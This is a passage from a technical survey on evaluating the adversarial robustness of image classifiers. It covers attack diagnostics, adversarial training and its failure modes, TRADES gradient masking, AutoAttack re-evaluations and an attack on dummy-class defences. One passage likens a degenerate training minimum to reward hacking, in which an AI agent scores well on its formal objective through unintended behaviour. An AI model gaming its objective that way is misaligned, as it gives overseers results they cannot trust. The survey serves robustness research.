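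Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the researchers had set it to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the altered networks label every original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

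A failed test does not prove that a figure is wrong, either. Four of the later attacks that broke these defences also failed the test. They may have been strong enough to refute the original claim but weaker than the best possible attack, or the planted examples may have been harder to find than the real ones. All 13 defences were weak, so the experiment cannot show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust network.

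The evaluator also has to choose how hard to make the test. Moving the new class boundary closer to the planted points makes the test harder because it leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. On one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that had reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest still found every planted example. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. The comparison with random guessing matters because an evaluator could make the test too easy.

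### Indicators from the attack's own path

Pintor and colleagues look for faults while an attack is running. They define six indicators, each with a usual repair:

| Fault | The indicator fires if | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Substitute a usable gradient |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random changes |
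| Discarded success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the network | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the source model but not the target | Attack the full defence |
| Stuck search | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Change the loss |

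The versions of PGD in four popular attack libraries had a flaw that made them discard successful attacks. They returned only the last image, even if PGD had found an adversarial example earlier and then stepped away from it. On k-Winners Take All, a defense that makes the loss jump unpredictably, the original attack left 67% accuracy. It had found and discarded adversarial examples for 23% of the images, so keeping them would have lowered accuracy to about 44% without any further search.

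Pintor and colleagues examined seven defences whose original evaluations had known faults, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator fired on every original attack, and repairing the attacks lowered accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. No indicator fired for PGD on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. Of the seven defences, k-Winners Take All kept the highest accuracy after the repairs, at 9%, and two indicators still fired on it. Those warnings were justified, because Tramèr and colleagues had already lowered the accuracy of a version of that defence to 0.16%. But Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose faults they already knew, and they point out that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator fires.

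Newer diagnostics have similar limits. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, can mask their gradients at some settings of the batch size, learning rate and robustness weight. Li and colleagues detect this masking with FOSC, which uses the gradient to estimate how much more an attack could gain. On its own, such a measure would indicate that PGD had converged on the rounded score, because a gradient of zero implies no further gain.

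Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of an attack shows how robust a network is. He trained two copies of a small network on images of clothing with pixel values from 0 to 1, using adversarial examples with a budget of 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. During PGD, the average loss rose to similar levels on both, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies under attack at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

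However, he recorded those curves at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. We would expect similar curves from two networks that are about equally robust at that budget. His gradient measurements are more useful. At the start of the attack, the directions of successive gradients had an average similarity of 0.758 on one network and 0.198 on the other, where 1 means identical directions. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy under PGD can therefore have very different gradients, so an erratic gradient is a reason to test the attack further but does not itself measure robustness.

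## Experiments that train models against an attack

The experiments so far ran the attack after training. Adversarial training runs it during training, so flaws in the attack affect what the network learns as well as its score.

### The training loop

Each update of the network has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack the current network on each image x to get a change δ within the budget.
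3. Compute the loss on x + δ, using the original label y.
4. Adjust the parameters θ to lower this loss, treating δ as fixed, and go on to the next batch.

In symbols, with η for the size of the adjustment:

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8. Each update therefore takes eight gradient computations instead of one. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because every image comes up again in the next epoch (one pass through the training set) with a new random start.

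The loop is meant to solve the min-max problem, and its justification depends on step 2. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, implies that if δ is the worst change for a smooth loss, then lowering the loss at x + δ also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because kinks in the networks make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on PGD's examples fell steadily during training.

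Training against a weak attack lowers only the surrogate adversarial risk, which can fall because the adversarial risk falls or because the obscurity rises. Suppose an image is a single pixel with value 120, the attack can change that value by at most 8, and the network errs whenever it is below 114. If the loss at 120 slopes upward toward lower values, a single-step attack moves the pixel to 112, and training on the result corrects the error. But a small ripple in the loss could reverse the slope at 120. The attack would then move the pixel to 128, which the network classifies correctly. The training loss would be low, so the update would change almost nothing and the error below 114 would remain.

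Training against a strong attack can also fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, some learned to give the same answer for every image, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images well.

### Training against a single step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that single-step training has two very different kinds of ideal solution. In both, the loss on the attack's examples is close to zero. In the first, the worst loss in the neighbourhood is close to zero too, so the network is robust. In the second,

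L(x_step, y) ≪ max over x′ in N_ε(x) of L(x′, y)

where x_step is the image the single-step attack returns. The network has become one on which the attack works badly. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

They found it in an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained partly on single-step examples. These are its accuracies at a budget of 16, next to those of an ordinary Inception v3:

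| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on single-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Single step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Single step, transferred from another network | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Two half-size steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Random half-size step, then a half-size gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |

The second network loses fewer than five points of accuracy under the attack used in training. Examples transferred from a different network reduce its accuracy more than examples made on the network itself, which is one of the warning signs from the previous section. The last row shows that the network's obscurity to the single-step attack, meaning how much that attack understates its adversarial risk, is at least 38 points.

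The last two attacks differ only in their first half-step, which follows the gradient in one and random signs in the other. On the ordinary network the gradient works better, as expected. But random signs work better on the trained network, so its gradient at the original image points in a less useful direction than a random one. The gradient has not vanished, since its average size is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

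A network could also score well by memorising what single-step examples look like, without the attack becoming any weaker. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by trying the examples on a third network, Inception v4. It misclassified 39.2% of the images made on the ordinary network but only 31.1% of those made on the one trained against the attack, which showed that training had made the attack produce weaker examples.

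Adding a random step to the training attack did not solve the problem in the paper's experiments. An MNIST network trained this way scored over 90% under the same attack but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. The paper's own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks. Because those networks' parameters stay fixed, the network being trained cannot weaken these examples. This raised Inception v3's accuracy under the worst of a set of transfer attacks from 59.2% to as much as 66.6%, but white-box attacks still succeeded about as often as before.

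### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues had also found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on single-step examples had no robustness to PGD, except at small budgets, where the loss is nearly linear and a single step finds much the same examples as PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that such networks often become fairly robust, then lose all their robustness within an epoch or two, which they named catastrophic overfitting. The networks lose robustness on the training images too, so they have overfitted to the attack rather than to particular images.

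Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
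| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Single-step training took about 12 minutes and PGD training 69, which explains why researchers have kept trying to make the cheap version work.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse during training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. In terms of risk, the surrogate that training minimises fell from 56.5% to 13.3%, while the adversarial risk rose to 100%. Someone tracking only the training attack would have seen a large gain in robustness.

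Until then the single step had been a good attack, with PGD reaching a loss at most 5% higher. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the change to the shape of the loss, which they measure by gradient alignment:

alignment = E over x and η of [ cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change within the budget, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the loss is linear throughout the neighbourhood, the alignment is 1 and a single step finds the worst change. During the collapse, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the gradient a few levels away.

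The same thing happened in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible.

### Whether a weak training attack is enough

Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders do not need strong attacks during training, as long as the examples cover the whole neighbourhood. In their view, a random start helps because it adds variety. A single step from the original image changes every pixel value by the full budget, so the network is never trained on smaller changes.

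Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by taking the variety away from PGD training. They pushed every pixel value in PGD's examples to the edge of the budget, and the networks were as robust as before, with 50.64% accuracy compared with 50.48%. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the total change smaller. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the typical change per pixel value is

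√( −10³/(6 × 8) + 10²/2 + 8²/3 ) ≈ 7.1 levels

and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. If so, a plain step of 7 levels without any randomness should do equally well, and it did. With early stopping, the two methods gave 45.35% and 45.60%.

The random start also stops working at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest budget at which single-step training succeeds from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. It can also fail when training runs longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

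Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the alignment falls. It makes single-step training about three times slower. They tested networks at the budget used in training, averaging over five runs without early stopping:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy at 8/255 | PGD accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.02% | 0.00% |
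| Single step, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Single step with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% for two-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. Training with more than one step is therefore no guarantee against catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used AutoAttack to check GradAlign for gradient masking. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3 points, to 44.54%, a typical drop for adversarially trained networks. At 16/255, it lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, to 20.56%. They describe this as the same tendency, but the drop is over a quarter of the remaining accuracy. They give no AutoAttack figure for ten-step PGD training at 16/255, so the larger drop might come from GradAlign or might affect every network trained with so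 large a budget.

Wong and colleagues' claim holds in some settings. For small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1, they computed the exact accuracy under the worst changes, which was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Both figures were less than a percentage point below the accuracy under a PGD attack. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, even without a random start. At 6/255, the random start seemed to reduce accuracy, which was 0.1% with it and 20.6% without it, but they did not repeat this compute-intensive experiment with other random seeds.

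### Remedies up to 2026

The simplest protection is to watch for the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This check takes little compute, but stopping early leaves the network undertrained, with 71.14% clean accuracy in their table. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to PGD training when a similar check fails, so training can continue.

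Other methods try to keep the single step accurate. *SORA* (2026) groups them by whether they add randomness, adapt the step size or choose better starting points. One method from 2025 sets the step size for each image according to how closely the direction of the random start matches that of the gradient. *SORA* proposes an attack that uses second-order information, which describes how the gradient changes.

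Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a planted pattern makes a network give a particular answer. On this view, the network comes to treat the attack's changes to the image as a trigger, and the remedy is to steer it back towards the image's informative features. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights. Both accounts could be right, since this drift might be how the network comes to rely on a trigger. In either case, the training loss does not reveal the collapse, because it measures only the attack that has stopped working.

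### Thermometer encoding

A training attack can take many steps and still be weak. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, like the marks on a thermometer. With values from 0 to 1 and l levels, the k-th entry is

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, the encoding turns a value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The designers wanted it to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Since the encoding has no useful derivative, they built an attack for it, called logit-space projected gradient ascent, and trained their network on seven steps of it.

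Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass only:

τ̂(x)_k = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

Rounding this up gives the original encoding. (The paper prints a formula that rounds down, which would turn nearly every entry into 0.) The stand-in has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel value exceeds the level, so PGD can tell which way to move. All these results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8:

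| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | The designers' attack | 50% |
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | PGD with the stand-in | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | The designers' attack | 80% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | 67% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | PGD with the stand-in | 30% |
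| Adversarial training without the encoding | PGD | 47% |

The first two rows show that the designers' attack was weak before adversarial training, because it left 50% accuracy on a network with no robustness. Training on the attack's examples then raised the score to 80%, but at least 50 points of that score were due to obscurity.

The designers' own paper reported the 67%. A transfer attack, made without access to the encoding, had beaten the white-box attack by 13 points, so they should have realized that the white-box attack was failing.

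The 30% accuracy is more damaging than the gap, because adversarial training reaches 47% without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training on a comparatively weak attack, which left the network unable to withstand a stronger one. The same thing later happened to k-Winners Take All.

### PGD training under a second attack

Uesato and colleagues tested whether PGD training produces a subtler version of the same problem. They trained a CIFAR-10 network as Mądry and colleagues had, and attacked it with both PGD and SPSA at a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, about two of the 1,000 they tested. Counting an image as correct only if the network withstood both attacks lowers the accuracy to about 46.8%.

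The comparison is informative because SPSA can often step across small ripples in the loss that would send PGD in the wrong direction. If training had distorted the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, SPSA should have found many that PGD missed, as it did with PixelDefend. Uesato and colleagues also compared the final margins image by image and found that the two attacks reached similar values on almost all images, so the attacks agree on individual images as well as on average.

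Athalye and colleagues also failed to refute the original claims for this defence. They say that Mądry and colleagues' evaluation had included all the tests for obfuscated gradients that Athalye's group uses. PGD's final losses from many random starts cluster together, which is also consistent with the original claims.

These results don't prove that the obscurity is low, and Uesato and colleagues call their result "far from conclusive". SPSA and PGD are both local searches that minimise the same margin loss, so both could miss a small, low-margin region far from the starting point. SPSA was also the weaker attack here, so its failure to find more is limited evidence.

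Later evidence suggests a small but real gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that AutoAttack typically lowers published PGD figures at this budget by 2 to 3 points. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training also suffers from the degenerate minimum. The collapse of some two-step runs at 16/255 shows that this can happen when the steps are few and the budget is large. For networks trained with seven or more steps at 8/255, no gap in these studies came close to the 38 points that Tramèr and colleagues measured after single-step training.

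### TRADES

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, changes what the inner attack maximises. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where f(x) is the network's output, KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and β sets the weight on robustness. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the output, without reference to the label. This resembles logit pairing, which had turned out to fool PGD.

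Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it can mask gradients by chance. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
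| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD than the other network, but it is only about half as accurate under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack lowers its accuracy far more than PGD does. A researcher who trained several networks and kept the one with the best PGD score would tend to select one with masked gradients.

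Li and colleagues then trained ten networks at each of several settings, and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With a learning rate (the η of the training loop) of 0.1, the counts were:

| Weight β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
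| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate also helped. At β = 3 with batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable with a learning rate of 0.1, and none were with 0.01. Instability was less common on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

During the unstable periods, the networks sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones. Catastrophic overfitting looks similar, but these networks were trained against an attack with many steps. Li and colleagues attribute the instability to the second term of the loss, whose gradient spiked when the instability began, while the first term's gradient stayed steady. Some networks recovered without intervention, with a slight fall in clean accuracy. This suggested adding random noise to the training images as a remedy whenever a measure of the attack's convergence indicates masking.

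*Auto-ART* lists the safety of TRADES as a contested claim, but the two sides are compatible. At β = 6, masking was rare in these experiments, and the regular run's 4-point difference between PGD and AutoAttack is not far from the usual gap. AutoAttack also exposed the unstable run, so published AutoAttack figures for TRADES do not contain this particular error. A PGD figure alone is unreliable, even if another network trained with the same settings has passed every check, because changing only the random seed can produce masking.

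## Standard attack suites and large re-evaluations

AutoAttack, the suite that exposed the unstable TRADES network, comes from the same paper as Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could have poor evaluations. They therefore combined four attacks, fixed all the settings and ran the suite on more than 50 published models.

### The four attacks

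AutoAttack runs these attacks separately on each image that the model classifies correctly:

1. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that chooses its own step size, with cross-entropy as the loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the scale-free loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes at most 5,000 queries per image.

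Unlike PGD, FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and one wrong class as flat, and moves the input towards that boundary. The original version compared all the wrong classes at every step, which would need too much memory for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeting them made the scale-free attack stronger on 35 of 36 networks, by up to 12 points. An untargeted attack probably tends to move toward whichever wrong class is closest at the start. The targeted version also had nine runs per image, while the untargeted one had five restarts, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

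### Square Attack

Square Attack changes one square patch of the image at a time:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each of the three colours, toss a coin and move every value of that colour in the square to the top or bottom of its allowed range.
3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it lowers the loss that the attack is minimising.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

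With a budget of 8, for example, a red value that was originally 120 becomes 112 or 128. In Croce and Hein's settings, the first squares cover 80% of the image, so on CIFAR-10 they are about 29 pixels wide.

Square Attack doesn't estimate a slope, but like SPSA it uses the linear score, which the classifier rounds to the nearest 0.001. An early square typically shifts that score by more than ten rounding steps, so the attack can tell which changes are harmful.

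### Results for 49 deterministic models

Croce and Hein keep the worst result for each image, so an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The rule matters in practice because each attack does badly on some networks. These six rows give accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scale-free | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
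| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation training, CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-Winners Take All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
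| Kernelised manifold mapping, MNIST | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On k-Winners Take All, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, the network's clean accuracy. Square Attack on its own lowered accuracy to 20.44%, because it doesn't depend on the gradients that this defence disrupts. When Croce and Hein gave it twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. The suite's estimate of 18.50% was therefore more than ten points too high.

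The scale-free attack was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points behind and FAB was once 59 points behind. Croce and Hein report a largest gap of 70 points for Square Attack, but their appendix includes a network on which Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and the scale-free attack left 0.01%.

They tested 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack's figure was lower than the published one for 48 of them, with a median drop of 3.9 points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, about a quarter of the total, and more than 30 points lower for 8. Small differences mean little because some papers had used only part of the test set.

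The exception had a published accuracy of 52.81%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%. The defence's designers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts and 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. So a careful evaluation by a defence's own designers can be as good as AutoAttack.

The re-evaluation also changed the ranking. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, the two with the highest published figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Both were less robust than the standard adversarially trained network, which came tenth, so the published figures would have misled someone using them to choose a method to build on.

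High clean accuracy was a warning sign in this group. The seven networks with the highest clean accuracy, all about 90% or more, each lost at least 15 points under AutoAttack. Of the other 18, only two lost more than 10.

On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine networks and tied for strongest on the ninth. The gradient-based attacks must therefore have missed adversarial examples on at least eight of these networks, including the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was usually the weakest of the four. An evaluator who had tested only on CIFAR-10 might have dropped it, and would then have overstated robustness on MNIST.

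These models are not a random sample of published defences. Croce and Hein took them from recent conferences, and several designers did not reply or could not supply a model. Defences that designers don't share could well be weaker than the rest, but we can't tell from the study.

### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein adapted the suite for randomised classifiers. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average loss over 20 queries. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different random draw can make the classification correct again.

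Croce and Hein ran nine tests on defences from three papers and averaged the accuracy over five runs. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published figure in all nine tests, and the gap was more than 10 points in seven. One classifier, JEM-10, had a published accuracy of about 47.6% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, which Croce and Hein had to estimate from results at other budgets. AutoAttack reduced this to 9.92%.

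Cross-entropy did better than the scale-free loss in these tests, although the scale-free loss usually does better on deterministic models. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the right answer after the first error, so the model is more likely to be wrong again on the next random draw.

### RobustBench and the current records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests more than 120 models with AutoAttack. Its maintainers restrict entries to exclude defences that only block gradient-based attacks. They also record the best known robust accuracy for each model, which may come from a different attack, and flag models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* noted that AutoAttack was still the standard tool.

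In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a large network from 2024 whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, almost 30 points higher than that of the standard adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, so high clean accuracy is no longer a reliable warning sign that robustness has been overstated.

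The second entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It is the same network with an added operator, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals around their averages. Such an operator can hide gradients much as rounding does. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with a smooth stand-in for the operator on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without the operator. The apparent gain of 1.6 points therefore disappears.

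Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still gives the uncorrected figure of 75.28% as the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network. Bunzel's survey covers 98 CIFAR-10 networks from 2018 to 2024, which average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.49% on unaltered images. Their accuracy on unaltered images is on average 7.59 points below that of the same or a similar architecture trained in the ordinary way.

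On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack is close to 60%. The record was 59.56% in 2024 until MeanSparse raised it to 59.64%, an increase too small to matter even if it holds under an adapted attack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on ImageNet. Wang replaces a robust network's last layer with one that compares each image's internal features with typical features for each class. This design obstructs gradients, so Wang searches for adversarial examples on two stand-ins, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and tests them on the real model. Only Square Attack searches the real model directly, and it is usually the weakest attack in AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

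In Wang's tests, the new layer improved the best network on each dataset by 2.3 points. The adapted attack on MeanSparse removed 2.2 points, so gains of this size are not yet strong evidence of a new record.

### Dummy classes

A leaderboard that uses a fixed attack suite rewards defences that are merely obscured to that suite as well as those that are robust. Designers can then end up optimising against the suite as a surrogate objective, much as the networks in the previous section were trained against a single-step attack. RobustBench's maintainers invite evaluations with adaptive attacks partly to keep defences from overadapting to AutoAttack.

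In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence whose design defeats all four attacks at once. The defence adds ten outputs to a ten-class network, one dummy class for each real class. The network learns to label an ordinary cat image "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat". The system then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat" before returning an answer.

Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has logits of 3.0 for cat, 4.0 for dummy cat and 3.5 for dog. The standard margin is 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0, so the attack's objective treats the picture as a success. But the system's final answer is still "cat". For the final answer to be wrong, some other class must beat both the true class y and its dummy y + K, where K is the number of real classes:

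max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of z_i < 0

For this picture, the left side is 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the attack has failed. AutoAttack's four search methods all push the image away from the true class, which is easiest to do by moving it into the dummy class. Combining the methods doesn't help because they all have the wrong objective.

DAWA pushes down both logits together. It adds two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy, after rescaling the logits to avoid the rounding problem described earlier. The true class gets this weight, and the dummy gets the rest:

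α = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · (z_y − z_{y+K}) ) )

The attack therefore concentrates on whichever of the two is currently higher, and the constant c controls how sharply it switches. Moderate values of c worked better than very large ones, which make the attack target only the higher of the two.

Yu, Feng and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255:

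| Training combined with dummy classes | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

The longer version also targets specific wrong classes. On the first network, DAWA surpassed AutoAttack's final result after three steps. A chart in the paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for this network instead of 58.61% and 29.52%, but the drop is about 30 points in both cases.

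The 29.52% is also low compared with ordinary adversarial training. Wong and colleagues' network, also a ResNet-18, has 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.34% clean accuracy. The training procedures differ, but dummy classes seem to have raised clean accuracy while making the network less robust.

### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

The main argument for a fixed suite is that it makes results comparable. If every paper uses the same attacks with the same settings, a defence can't look better merely because its designers tuned their attack less carefully. Running the suite also takes no expertise. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

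Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because an attacker must work out which parts of a defence matter and choose an objective to suit them. The dummy-class defence supports this, because no amount of computation would have corrected AutoAttack's objective.

Three of the thirteen defences that they re-attacked also appear among Croce and Hein's deterministic models, which allows a rough comparison:

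| Defence | Accuracy under the hand-made attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Under 0.5% | 0.00% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners Take All | 0.16% | 18.50% |

On the first two defences, the suite did as well as experts who had studied each one. The comparison is loose, because AutoAttack had about twice the budget on the diverse ensemble and the two k-Winners Take All networks had different architectures. Still, it suggests that a fixed suite can expose many weak defences without adaptation, provided they fail in ways its designers anticipated.

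A low AutoAttack score is enough to refute a claim of robustness. A high score is good evidence of robustness for a conventional adversarially trained network, whose gradients are informative and whose outputs fit the attack's assumptions. It is much weaker evidence for a defence that adds an unusual component, such as MeanSparse, dummy classes or a diffusion purifier.

### Programs that build attacks

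Whether adaptive attacks can be automated depends partly on how much freedom the program has. The simplest approach is to let it choose the members of a suite. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, start with an empty suite and repeatedly add the attack that breaks the most new images per step:

choose attack a and number of steps t to maximise [ Q(suite plus a for t steps) − Q(suite) ] / t

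Here Q is the share of images that the suite breaks. Suppose attack A breaks 50 images in 100 steps and attack B breaks 40 in 50 steps. B is added first because it breaks 0.8 images per step, compared with 0.5 for A. If B missed 20 of the images that A breaks, A would then add only 0.2 new images per step, and a third attack that breaks 15 new images in 50 steps would be added before A.

As a suite grows, the number of new images that a given attack would break never increases. Liu and colleagues use this fact to prove that their suite achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same pool of attacks and the same total number of steps. The guarantee covers only that pool and the network and images used to build the suite.

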